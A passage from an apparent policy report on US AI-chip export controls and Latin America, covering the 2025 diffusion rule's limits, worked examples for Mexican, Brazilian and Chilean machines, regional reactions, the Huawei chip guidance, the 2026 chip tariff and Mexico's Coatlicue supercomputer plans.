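A government could also ask for a higher limit. If it gave the United States satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips, BIS could raise the national limit by up to 100 percent, to 1,580 million TPP, or almost 100,000 H100s. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. A seller could also start the process by using its license application to request an increase and name the foreign officials to contact. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries with such agreements was empty. BIS did not define exactly what a government would have to promise, which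 left Washington considerable room to make other demands.

An approved local company or institution could hold far more chips, about 100,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2025, and none of them counted toward the national limit. It had to meet the US government's highest standard for civilian cloud security, have an accredited assessor certify this every year, and send BIS an inventory and a customer list twice a year. It also had to let US officials inspect its records on site and could not depend on Chinese AI chips or networking equipment. The rule is inconsistent about whether the applicant's government also needed an agreement with the United States. Under one passage, officials "may" seek assurances first, but another makes an agreement a condition of eligibility.

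The last route was to rent from an approved company headquartered in Tier 1, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Such a company could build data centers in almost any Tier 2 country without a separate license for each. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have installed 70,000 in Brazil, more than Brazil's national limit, and none would have counted against that limit. A government could not use this status to own a machine, because the owner of the chips had to hold the approval. If a different company ran the data center, it needed approval too.

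### Three machines under the rule

Three examples show how the rule would have applied to public buyers: Coatlicue, the 14,480-GPU supercomputer that Mexico's government announced in November 2025; a planned 7,200-petaflop Brazilian AI supercomputer; and a hypothetical 100-chip cluster at a Chilean university. Mexico and Brazil made these plans after enforcement had ended, so the calculations describe what the rule would have required if BIS had kept it.

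The calculations use 15,800 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200, the value implied by CSIS's conversion. They assume that each machine contains only one kind of AI chip and that the buyer has its own small-order allowance.

| Machine | Total TPP | Share of national limit | Calendar years needed under the small-order exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 14,480 H100-class chips | 229 million | 29% | 9 |
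| Mexico, 14,480 B200-class chips | 521 million | 66% | 20 |
| Brazil, 7,200 petaflops at 4 bits | 29 million | 4% | 2 |
| Brazil, 7,200 petaflops at 8 bits | 58 million | 7% | 3 |
| Brazil, 7,200 petaflops at 16 bits | 115 million | 15% | 5 |
| Chile, 100 H100s | 1.6 million | 0.2% | 1 |
| Chile, 100 B200s | 3.6 million | 0.5% | 1 |

Mexico would have needed a license, or approved status for the body that owned the computer. With H100-class chips, the license would have been routine. With B200s, one government computer would have used two-thirds of the country's limit, leaving about 17,000 H100-equivalents for all other licensed buyers in Mexico combined until the end of 2027. If private data centers had applied first and used more than a third of the limit, BIS would have refused part of the government's order.

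Spreading deliveries over several years would not have helped, because the limit was cumulative. It could also have meant more applications, since licenses were normally valid for only one year. An agreement to double the limit would have helped by cutting the B200 machine's share of it to a third. Approved status would also have been enough, because even the B200 version is smaller than the first quarterly allowance BIS set for an approved local company.

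Brazil's case depends on the number format. At 4 bits, 7,200 petaflops (7.2 million trillion operations per second) comes to 28.8 million TPP, which exceeds the annual small-order allowance by only 1.9 million, or about 120 H100s. LNCC could have avoided needing a license by taking half the machine in December and the other half in January, because the rule counted what a buyer received in each calendar year and did not limit the number of shipments. BIS might have objected to such obvious splitting, but the wording allowed it. If the 7,200 petaflops included the doubling that suppliers get by assuming sparsity, the true figure would be 14.4 million TPP, and LNCC could have taken the whole machine in one delivery.

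At 8 bits, Brazil would have needed deliveries in three calendar years, but these could have fit into little more than 12 months if the first came in December and the last in January. At 16 bits, it would have needed deliveries in five calendar years, with more than three years between the first chip and the last. The early chips would have been outdated before the machine was complete, so a license would have been the sensible choice. The licensed purchase would have used less than a sixth of Brazil's limit.

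The rule would have had little effect on the Chilean university, which would have used the small-order exception. If it bought H100s, its supplier would have sent BIS one certificate. If it bought B200s, the shipment would have been just above 3.2 million TPP, so the supplier would also have had to notify BIS by email beforehand, unless it split the delivery into smaller shipments.

### Quantity, delay and uncertainty

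None of these machines would have exceeded the national limit on its own. The top-five supercomputer in Brazil's 2024 plan wouldn't have either, since it might have required 13,000 to 15,000 H100s, or 26 to 30 percent of the limit. Money was a tighter constraint than the limit. CSIS estimates that a full national allocation of H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, while Brazil had set aside about $330 million for its entire machine, including the chips.

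The licensing procedure would have caused more trouble than the quota, at least for Brazil. A license application had to include a purchase order or an equally firm contract. The order could be conditional on approval, but a government would still have had to finish its tender and choose a supplier before BIS would consider the sale. If a losing bidder challenged the award or construction ran late, the license might expire before the chips shipped. The seller could ask for an extension, or for a longer license at the start if it explained why it needed one.

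The only evidence on how long approval might take comes from G42 in the Gulf, whose negotiations took months. It isn't a close comparison, because G42's Chinese ties caused the delay and the negotiations took place before the rule existed. BIS set itself a 30-day target for deciding complete applications from Tier 1 cloud companies, but none for local companies in Tier 2. CSIS also expected local companies to find compliance harder, since the large American providers already had most of the required security and reporting systems.

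The inspections might have been the hardest condition for a government buyer to accept. Brazil's 2025 plan called for control over national data and critical technologies, but a Brazilian laboratory with approved status would have had to open its records to American officials. An ordinary license was less intrusive but more uncertain. BIS had not said what the limit would be after 2027, and the rule appeared a week before a new president took office. A ministry planning a five-year project could not have known whether it could expand the machine or which rules would apply when the chips were ready. These problems are inferred from the text of the rule, since BIS stopped enforcing it before any buyer could encounter them.

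### The argument over the rule

Supporters pointed out that computing power is scarce and physical, which makes it easier to control than software or ideas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* calls control of AI hardware the most promising way to steer AI's spread toward the United States and its allies. A senior White House official told reporters that American models were only six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones (Defense One, 2025). If that was right, even a modest number of chips diverted through third countries could matter, and a worldwide rule would stop smugglers from moving to the next uncontrolled country.

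Winter-Levy considers much of this reasoning sound. He expected the rule to have a limited effect on most countries because few had the ambition or means to build very large data centers. The three examples support that view for Latin America. He also reports that the Biden administration responded to the fear that buyers would turn to China by arguing that Chinese companies could not yet meet demand at home and so had few advanced chips to export.

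Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and Oracle attacked it in even stronger terms, but both had sales to lose. Brookings has no such stake and is nearly as critical. It argues that the rule created an artificial shortage and would drive countries, including Brazil, to invest in alternatives to American chips. It also points out, fairly, that people use these chips for much more than AI. An H100 counts for the same TPP whether Petrobras uses it to look for oil or to train a language model.

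The American cloud companies were probably far below the 7 percent limit in all four countries. The limit applied to where a company installed its own chips, not to its sales. CSIS notes that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data center capacity was already in Tier 1 and that Latin America trailed other regions in planned capacity. Brookings is therefore less convincing when it predicts that the limit would lead approved companies to concentrate on about three large markets, such as India and Brazil, and that even these would not get enough.

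The better objection is that the rule should not have restricted Latin America at all. BIS published no evidence of diversion through Brazil, Mexico, Chile or Colombia, and CSIS associates the diversion risk mainly with Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. CSIS accepts that most Tier 2 countries were never going to compete at the frontier, but argues that forbidding them to try makes them more likely to look for a way out of American control. The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, although by then it was under a president of the other party.

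The rule would also have favored renting over owning. A Latin American government could have used tens of thousands of chips in an American company's local data center without applying for anything, while owning the same number would have required a license, a share of the national limit or regular inspections. BIS intended this because it trusted the large cloud companies to keep Chinese customers out. Rented computing would therefore have been the easiest kind to get, even for governments that were trying to move away from it and own their machines.

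## Government objections and the rules that followed, January 2025 to mid-2026

Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia are not known to have publicly protested their placement in Tier 2, the middle group of countries in the January 2025 diffusion rule, which faced caps on chip imports. Other governments and the American chip industry objected, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Ordinary buyers in the four countries could then order chips without a license, as they had in 2024, but they did not know what would replace the rule.

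### Four quiet governments

The news did reach the region. An AP report in Spanish listed Mexico among the countries that might face limited access. Brasil de Fato's *China classifica novas restrições dos EUA às exportações de chips como violação* (2025) reported China's objections, and Nvidia posted its complaint in Portuguese on its Brazilian blog.

*Cronología de la política exterior de México* (Romero Gutiérrez, Sosa Fuentes and colleagues, 2025) lists the Mexican foreign ministry's main activities, based on official statements and national newspapers. On January 6, Foreign Secretary Juan Ramón de la Fuente told Mexico's ambassadors that foreign policy had to adapt to subjects such as AI. On January 13, the day BIS released the rule, he was in Sonora talking about the national development plan and the rights of Mexican migrants. The entries for the next eight weeks deal mostly with deportations,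 consulates, guns and border security. They mention AI once, when Mexico backed G20 priorities that included AI governance, and never mention chips. Because a chronology is selective, this is only weak evidence that the ministry said nothing about chips.

Colombia published a national AI policy in February 2025, a month after the rule. According to BNamericas' *Colombia releases AI policy to boost ethical use of the technology*, the policy included three data centers planned with the United Arab Emirates, which was itself in Tier 2.

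Governments could also have objected in writing, because BIS accepted public comments until mid-May. The docket had received 67 comments by then, according to BIS (2025), but the count does not show who sent them. A Latin American ministry may have sent one, or may have complained privately through its embassy.

These governments probably stayed silent because the rule had not yet harmed them. Sellers did not have to comply until May 15, and the exception for small orders would have covered nearly every public machine in the region. Mexico had not announced its large supercomputer, and Brazil had not begun to buy the one in its 2024 plan. Brazil did protest US tariffs on steel, which had an immediate cost. Its foreign and industry ministries issued a joint note calling them "unjustifiable and mistaken", as Congresso em Foco's *Tarifas de Trump sobre o aço são injustificáveis, diz Itamaraty*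 reported. Brazil's exports in that sector had been worth $3.2 billion in 2024, about ten times the budget for the promised supercomputer.

Chile also spoke up in a later dispute over a proposed submarine cable to China. When the US State Department sanctioned three Chilean officials, Foreign Minister Alberto van Klaveren rejected the sanctions and said Chile wanted to stay out of such rivalries, according to Zol FM's *Chile rechaza declaraciones de EE.UU*. That preference might also have discouraged Chile from taking a public position on chips, where the underlying dispute was again between the United States and China.

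All four governments had a further reason to wait, because the rule came out a week before Donald Trump took office. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who issued it, said she expected the next administration might change it. One analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* predicted that Trump could use the country list as a bargaining tool, as he did with tariffs. A government that believed this would have had little to gain from complaining about the old list. These explanations are inferences from the circumstances, and they fit Mexico, Chile and Colombia better than Brazil, whose planned top-five machine might have used more than a quarter of its national limit.

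### Who did object

*New clampdown on chip exports from the US; the EU responds* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that the European Union said it was "concerned". The rule split the EU's single market by placing ten member states in the favored first tier and the other 17 in the second, which made the EU's position more awkward than Latin America's. The EU presented itself as an opportunity for the United States and offered to work with the next administration. China's commerce ministry called the rule a flagrant violation of international trade rules. China had been under US chip controls since 2022, so its interests differed from those of countries facing limits for the first time.

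In July 2025 Malaysia, another Tier 2 country, tried to ease American worries about smuggling by requiring permits to move high-performance US chips through its territory. Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025) reported that a former BIS official thought this might persuade Washington to exempt Malaysia from the next chip rules. It did not, and the rule BIS issued in November 2026 named Malaysia along with Brazil.

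American industry raised most of the objections. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reported complaints from Nvidia and four trade associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the government had rushed the rule out without meaningful advice from companies and would hand markets to foreign competitors. Raimondo replied that her department had consulted the industry, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said agencies had met repeatedly over eight months. The association later argued in an 11-page comment to BIS that the rule would affect "a vast array of mainstream computing projects" and objected to the exclusion of NATO allies such as Poland from the first tier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

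Technology companies disagreed about the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, arguing that the limits would curb chip smuggling and help the United States stay ahead of China.

Independent analysts came closest to the argument a Latin American government might have made. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in a statement quoted by TechTarget that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China could alienate partners and strengthen China's position. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that both industry and American allies protested before BIS dropped the rule. There is no sign that pressure from Brazil, Mexico, Chile or Colombia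 contributed to that decision.

### Brazil's argument about sovereignty

Brazil was calling for AI sovereignty before the US rule existed. In 2024 the science minister, Luciana Santos, said in remarks published by Serpro that large technology companies coveted Brazil's data and that the country needed its own sovereign cloud. She was talking about control of data and the sites that store it, and the government's complaint was more with foreign companies than with foreign export controls.

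In July 2025 Brazil took the argument to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, India, China and South Africa. At the summit he hosted in Rio de Janeiro, President Lula warned that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries", according to D’Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The leaders signed a statement on AI governance, which BRICS published. Its section on digital sovereignty supports every country's right to write its own rules, build research capacity, protect data and "foster technological autonomy".

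Another passage calls in general terms for international cooperation to give countries, especially low- and middle-income ones, access to AI technologies and "critical components" (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). AI chips are an obvious example of such components. This was the closest Brazil came in 2025 to a formal objection to US chip controls, but the passage names neither the United States nor its export rules. China and Russia also had much stronger reasons than Brazil to want it, because the controls shut them out almost completely, and the leaders signed it eight weeks after BIS had said it would not enforce the limits on Brazil.

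The dispute with Washington escalated sharply three days later, on July 9, when Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. To justify it, he claimed that Brazil was conducting a "witch hunt" against its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, who was about to stand trial for an attempted coup. The Brazilian government then launched a social media campaign with the slogan "National sovereignty", according to Correio Braziliense (2025). In a televised address on July 17, Lula called the tariff threat "unacceptable blackmail" but promised to respond with diplomacy, Máximo (2025) reported.

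In this dispute, sovereignty mainly meant the independence of Brazil's courts. In a note issued on July 30, *O Brasil é um país soberano e democrático* (2025), the Brazilian government condemned American interference in the justice system and defended Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge under US sanctions. The argument spread to technology in late August, when Trump threatened further tariffs on countries that taxed or regulated digital companies. Lula answered that those companies would have to obey Brazilian law and that the United States was behaving like the "emperor of the planet", according to *Lula* (2025), published by the left-wing outlet Resumen English.

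The tariffs plausibly changed how Brazilian officials saw their dependence on American chips. They showed that Washington would use trade to punish a Brazilian court's decision, and so might also restrict what Brazil could import. None of these statements makes that connection, though. The final version of Brazil's AI plan, which warned of "technological curtailment", appeared in June, before the tariffs, so they cannot explain the warning, but they made an existing argument more urgent and more popular.

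### A rule that BIS would not enforce

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before sellers would have had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Portugal News (2025) described the rule as particularly important for Portugal, which was in Tier 2 while neighboring Spain was in Tier 1.

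The headline was misleading because BIS had not yet rescinded the rule. A US agency makes a regulation by publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and normally has to publish another regulation to remove it. On May 13 the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told his enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement but gave no date for either. It did not repeal the rule until November 2026.

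It is unclear why the repeal took 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that the outlines of the replacement were never fully settled. BIS may also have wanted to keep parts of the old rule, since the repeal preserved the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for chip manufacturing.

In the meantime, suppliers could find different answers in the regulations and on the BIS website. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a former Commerce Department official who advises exporters and who, in June 2025, would still have told a client to follow the rule as published. BIS was promising tougher penalties at the time and had considered extending the period in which it could pursue old violations, so a company that relied on a web announcement might have to defend its decision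 years later. Some companies also heard that they could still use the rule's exceptions, although BIS planned to abolish the rule.

In practice, most buyers in Latin America, such as a Brazilian ministry or a Mexican university, could order any number of Nvidia or AMD chips without a US license. National limits and annual allowances no longer mattered, and Brazilian assemblers could again supply local laboratories freely. The doubt mattered mainly for very large machines, because even a seller as cautious as Laird could have supplied up to about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, if BIS still honored it.

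Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement into the same part of the regulations as its new worldwide controls. When BIS stopped enforcing the new controls, some companies wondered whether the earlier requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

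A Chilean university buying chips for itself could ignore this. But if it rented computing power from a Chinese cloud company's local subsidiary, the subsidiary would have needed US approval for new Nvidia chips. Any supplier also had to find out who ultimately owned its customer.

### The warning about Huawei's chips

BIS issued three guidance documents on the day it dropped the rule. One told companies how to spot buyers who might pass chips on to China, and another warned them about letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips. The third, which had the widest reach, concerned the Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, the most obvious alternative for a government that did not want to depend on Nvidia.

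In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that statement with a milder one about alerting industry to "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the updated release on May 16.

The change of wording made less difference than it seemed to, because BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the legal document behind the press release, still addresses people and companies "in the United States and abroad". It names three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and covers every other Chinese-designed chip powerful enough to fall under the US controls. Penalties can include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, which would bar the offender from obtaining American goods and technology.

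The legal argument has several steps:

1. Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, that would put the chips under US jurisdiction even if they never left China.
2. Someone would therefore have needed a US license to send the designs to the factory or the finished chips back to the designer. Huawei's presence on a US blacklist could also have required a license.
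3. Without those licenses, the chips are probably the product of a violation.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

The word "knowing" in the guidance matters because, in export law, it includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. By announcing that a violation was highly probable, BIS made it hard for any later buyer to plead ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) compares this with the lists BIS published of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of US controls. Companies that refueled or repaired a listed plane could no longer claim not to know its history.

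The guidance gave buyers two ways to avoid penalties. They could ask the supplier to show that BIS had authorized both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chip, though Huawei was unlikely to have such documents. BIS also promised not to punish anyone who obtained a chip only to test its technical capabilities, but a public computing center could not run a research service under that exception.

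BIS officials told industry groups that a company could be liable for supplying any part that a third party would build into a server with an Ascend chip, or for updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, doubts that the law reaches that far, because such a company is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that its members often cannot tell whether a customer has these chips.

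On paper, the guidance could bind a Brazilian laboratory that had never dealt with an American company, but US officials cannot inspect or fine a public institution in Brazil without help from Brazilian authorities. Their main leverage is over supplies, because a center that already runs American hardware could lose access to replacement chips and software. LNCC, the Brazilian laboratory with 392 Nvidia GPUs, had far more to lose than a new center equipped entirely by Huawei. Companies supplying networks, storage and software for a Chinese machine would face the same risk and might refuse the work or ask for legal guarantees. These risks gave the guidance some force even if BIS never brought a case in Latin America. The guidance was still in place when Brazil decided in August 2026 to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers.

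### A narrow tariff, a sales program and a draft rule

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips imported into the United States. It took effect on January 15, two days after BIS made it easier to get a license to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff essentially carried out Trump's earlier promise that the US government would receive 25 percent of those sales. But it also applied to chips that passed through the United States on their way to customers in other countries.

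The tariff covers only two narrow bands of chips, defined by total processing performance (TPP) and by how fast a chip can read its memory. The first band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and from 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second runs from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP and from 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. Checking common chips against these bands shows how selective it is:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Covered? |
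|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, but its faster memory puts it in the first band. The much more powerful B200 is above both bands, so neither applies to it.

A Latin American buyer could avoid the tariff by choosing a chip it did not cover or a route that bypassed the United States. If a supplier imported H200 servers worth $10 million into Texas and then sold them to a Mexican university, it would owe $2.5 million in tariffs and would probably try to pass on the cost. If the same servers went straight to the university from a factory in Mexico or France, nobody would owe this tariff. The exemptions covered uses inside the United States, such as large data centers, research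 and public services, so they did not help foreign governments. Mayer Brown thought officials might still clarify how the tariff applied to companies importing chips for resale to American partners.

The American AI exports program also went ahead. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to encourage groups of US companies to sell complete packages of chips, networks, AI models and applications abroad, with diplomatic support and financing help. It did not change any license requirements. Such a package might have suited a government that wanted a working service quickly, but it fit poorly with Brazil's plan, which set aside R$1.1 billion for Brazilian datasets and language models.

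By mid-2026 the worldwide replacement for the diffusion rule was still only in draft, so an ordinary public buyer in any of the four countries still needed no US license. A draft reported in the press in March 2026 would again have required US approval for AI chip exports to most of the world, with lighter checks for small orders and commitments from the buyer's government for the largest clusters. As described, it would have subjected most university purchases in the region to only light checks, while a national supercomputer with thousands of chips could have needed a fuller review.

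## Mexico's plan for the Coatlicue supercomputer

On November 26, 2025, President Claudia Sheinbaum's government announced a public supercomputer called Coatlicue, after the Aztec mother of the gods. Six months earlier, the US government had said it would not enforce its planned limits on chip exports to Mexico. Officials said Coatlicue would cost 6 billion pesos (about $327 million), have 14,480 GPUs and run at 314 petaflops. In October 2026 the project was still going through soil studies and permits. The government had not named a supplier, and there is no public sign that it has bought any of the chips.

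### What the government announced

The science ministry (Secihti) and the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT) lead the project. They allowed 24 months for everything from planning to switching the machine on, according to Secihti (2025). José Antonio Peña Merino, who heads ATDT, listed four purposes: solving public problems that need heavy computation, scientific research, support for startups, and paid computing services for companies. The paid services are supposed to cover their own costs.

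Officials have since described the uses in more detail. The state oil company, Pemex, would process seismic data to look for oil, much as Petrobras does in Brazil, according to El Economista's *La supercomputadora Coatlicue estará en la unidad Zacatenco del IPN* (2026). Coatlicue would also be used to forecast weather, estimate water supplies and search customs records for signs of corruption. The government also wants to train language models for its own institutions, according to Knobloch's *Mexico to Receive National Supercomputer*. Much of this is simulation and data analysis, so Coatlicue would be a general scientific computer as well as an AI machine.

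Jorge Luis Pérez Hernández, who coordinates digital infrastructure at ATDT, told El Economista that Coatlicue would be "100% Mexican", unlike the region's largest supercomputer, which he said belonged to a private company. He presumably meant Pégaso, although the Brazilian state controls its owner, Petrobras. The government's claim that Coatlicue would be seven times as powerful as Pégaso was slightly out of date. Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute (IPN) points out that Petrobras had started up a more powerful machine, Harpia, the month before.

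### Do the figures fit together?

The announcement does not give the number format behind the 314 petaflops. UNAM, by contrast, specified 64-bit arithmetic for its own, much smaller cluster.

Dividing Coatlicue's speed by its 14,480 GPUs gives 21.7 trillion operations per second for each one. That is far too low for the short number formats used in AI. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so about 320 of them would be enough to reach 314 petaflops. The figure makes sense only as a 64-bit speed, and even then it does not match any recent Nvidia chip:

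| Nvidia chip | Announced | 64-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Speed of 14,480 chips (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 282 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 970 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 40 | about 580 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 1.3 | about 19 |

The A100 comes closest, since conventional processors could supply the missing 32 petaflops. But it was already five years old when Sheinbaum's government announced Coatlicue, so it would be a strange choice for a flagship supercomputer.

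A better clue is MareNostrum 5, the main computer at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which is advising Mexico. BSC's *MareNostrum 5* lists its theoretical speed and its two main groups of nodes, and the resemblance to Coatlicue is striking:

| | MareNostrum 5 | Coatlicue as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed | 314 petaflops | 314 petaflops |
| Nodes or chassis | 7,528 in the two main groups | about 7,500 |
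| GPUs | 4,480 | 14,480 |

Coatlicue and MareNostrum 5 have identical stated speeds and nearly identical chassis counts, but their GPU counts differ by exactly 10,000. Officials may have modeled Coatlicue on MareNostrum 5 and mistakenly added a digit to the number of GPUs. A count of 4,480 H100s would fit the stated speed, because they would supply 300 petaflops and conventional processors could supply the rest. This explanation is inferred from the figures, and Mexican officials are not known to have given it.

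However, El Economista reported in June 2026 that the design had about 200 cabinets, which would put 72 GPUs in each, the same number as in Nvidia's B200 racks. Those racks hold 18 computing trays each, though, so 200 of them would contain 3,600 trays, not 7,500. They would also be much faster than 314 petaflops. The government may still be planning around a mixture of designs.

At 14,480 GPUs, the budget comes to about $22,600 per GPU, which has to cover a share of the servers, network, storage and cooling as well as the chip. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' estimate of $1.25 billion for a full national allocation under the January 2025 rule works out to about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the chips alone would cost $362 million, more than the whole budget.

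Complete machines have usually cost more per GPU. Brazil's Santos Dumont upgrade cost about $45,000 per AI chip, including the rest of the equipment. FCCN, the Portuguese research network, puts MareNostrum 5's total budget at €223 million. That comes to almost €50,000 per GPU, but it overstates the cost of GPUs because most of the machine's nodes contain only conventional processors. El Capitan cost the US government far less, roughly $13,500 for each of about 44,500 AMD chips, but a first-time buyer could not expect such terms.

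Mexico could therefore afford 14,480 GPUs only with a very good deal or with older chips. If the real number is 4,480, the budget allows about $73,000 per GPU, which is comfortably enough. With H100-class chips, the smaller machine would have used 9 percent of Mexico's limit under the January 2025 rule, compared with 29 percent for the announced machine.

Officials have also said that Coatlicue would be among the ten largest supercomputers in the world, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s eagerly awaited supercomputing program launches*. MareNostrum 5 shows how quickly a machine can lose such a rank. *MareNostrum5* (Vicente, 2025) notes that its GPU section was eighth in the TOP500 in November 2023, and BSC gives its measured speed at that time as 138 petaflops. It has since reached 175 petaflops, but by June 2025 fifth place required 561. If Coatlicue performs like MareNostrum 5,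 it is unlikely to enter the top ten in 2028.

### Borrowed computing in Barcelona

Mexico arranged to use MareNostrum 5 before it announced Coatlicue. On November 19, 2025, BSC signed a memorandum with two Mexican public research centers, Infotec and Ipicyt. The agreement created a Mexican Supercomputing Center inside BSC, where Mexican specialists would work on public problems while Mexico built Coatlicue, according to Secihti's *México avanza en la construcción de la Supercomputadora más grande* (2025). Pérez expected priority projects to start in January 2026, but El Economista dates the first use to March.

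In the first project, staff from Mexico's National Meteorological Service are putting decades of records into a common format for models of cyclones, droughts, heavy rain and heat waves. The service has more than 76 years of data, according to *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026). El Economista reports that the Barcelona machine can cut some calculations from weeks to hours, and that the results must be public and free for government agencies, universities and research centers. The models are supposed to move to Coatlicue later.

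The Mexican center is working on two other projects, according to Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026). With the tax authority, SAT, it is looking for companies that issue invoices for sales that never happened, which their customers use to reduce their taxes. With the Mexican Social Security Institute (IMSS), it is trying to improve medical appointment scheduling. Finding false invoices among tens of billions of documents is a more convincing use for a supercomputer than scheduling appointments, which may depend more on the number of doctors than on computing power.

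The size of Mexico's share is unclear. Secihti's announcement of the memorandum gives no number of GPUs or hours, and Mexico has to share the machine with European researchers. By Vicente's figures, MareNostrum's GPUs have a combined theoretical speed of 4.48 exaflops (4,480 petaflops) on their tensor cores, so even a small share could far exceed what Mexican universities have at home. In January 2026 the European Union's supercomputing body signed a €129 million contract to expand the machine for AI, according to digital.gob.es' *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer PaulNostrum 5* (2026), a Spanish government page whose translated title misnames the machine. The expansion costs a little under half as much as Coatlicue.

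Secihti said the specialists in Barcelona would process Mexican data "with total sovereignty". This can only refer to control over the work and its results, because the site is in Spain and the GPUs are Nvidia's. The arrangement has an advantage under US export rules. Spain was in Tier 1 in January 2025, so chips installed there would not have counted against Mexico's limit, even if Mexican researchers used them.

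### Delays, and no known purchase

The schedule began to slip almost immediately:

| Date | Site | Construction | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Decision due in January 2026 | To begin in January 2026 | 24 months later |
| Spring 2026 | Undecided | To begin in the second half of 2026 | Up to two years later |
| June 2026 | IPN campus, Zacatenco | To begin in August 2026 | Two years later |
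| October 2026 | Cinvestav campus, Zacatenco | Soil studies and permits under way | No new date |

An Agence France-Presse report published by SpaceDaily gave the original dates, as did Riviera Maya News, which also reported that a specialized committee would choose the site. E&E News' *Mexico bets on supercomputer to combat extreme weather events* (2026) described the project as "still in its early stages" in late March 2026. Mexico News Daily then reported the move to the second half of the year.

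On June 5, the government set up a technical committee and announced that it would build Coatlicue at IPN's Zacatenco campus in the north of Mexico City. Work was to begin in August, according to Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”*. In October, Pérez said the site was Cinvestav, a nearby research center with historic ties to IPN. The two descriptions may refer to neighboring land, or the government may have moved the project a short distance.

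Vanguardia's *Pepe Merino anuncia avances de la supercomputadora Coatlicue durante conferencia de Sheinbaum* (2026) reported that Merino presented an update at Sheinbaum's press conference on September 24. The most recent detailed account came 11 days later, when Pérez told Heraldo Radio that the team was studying the soil, obtaining permits, and working with the state electricity company, CFE, and the grid operator, Cenace, on the power supply. If two years of construction started immediately after that, the machine would be ready in late 2028, almost a year later than first promised.

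Press coverage had not identified a tender, supplier or contract for Coatlicue by then. Vanguardia's *Coatlicue* (2026), published the same day as Merino's update, said in a summary line that Mexico had already "invested" the 6 billion pesos, but the accompanying text referred to a planned investment. An early contract for studies or design could have gone unnoticed, but as far as public evidence shows, Mexico has not bought the chips or the computer.

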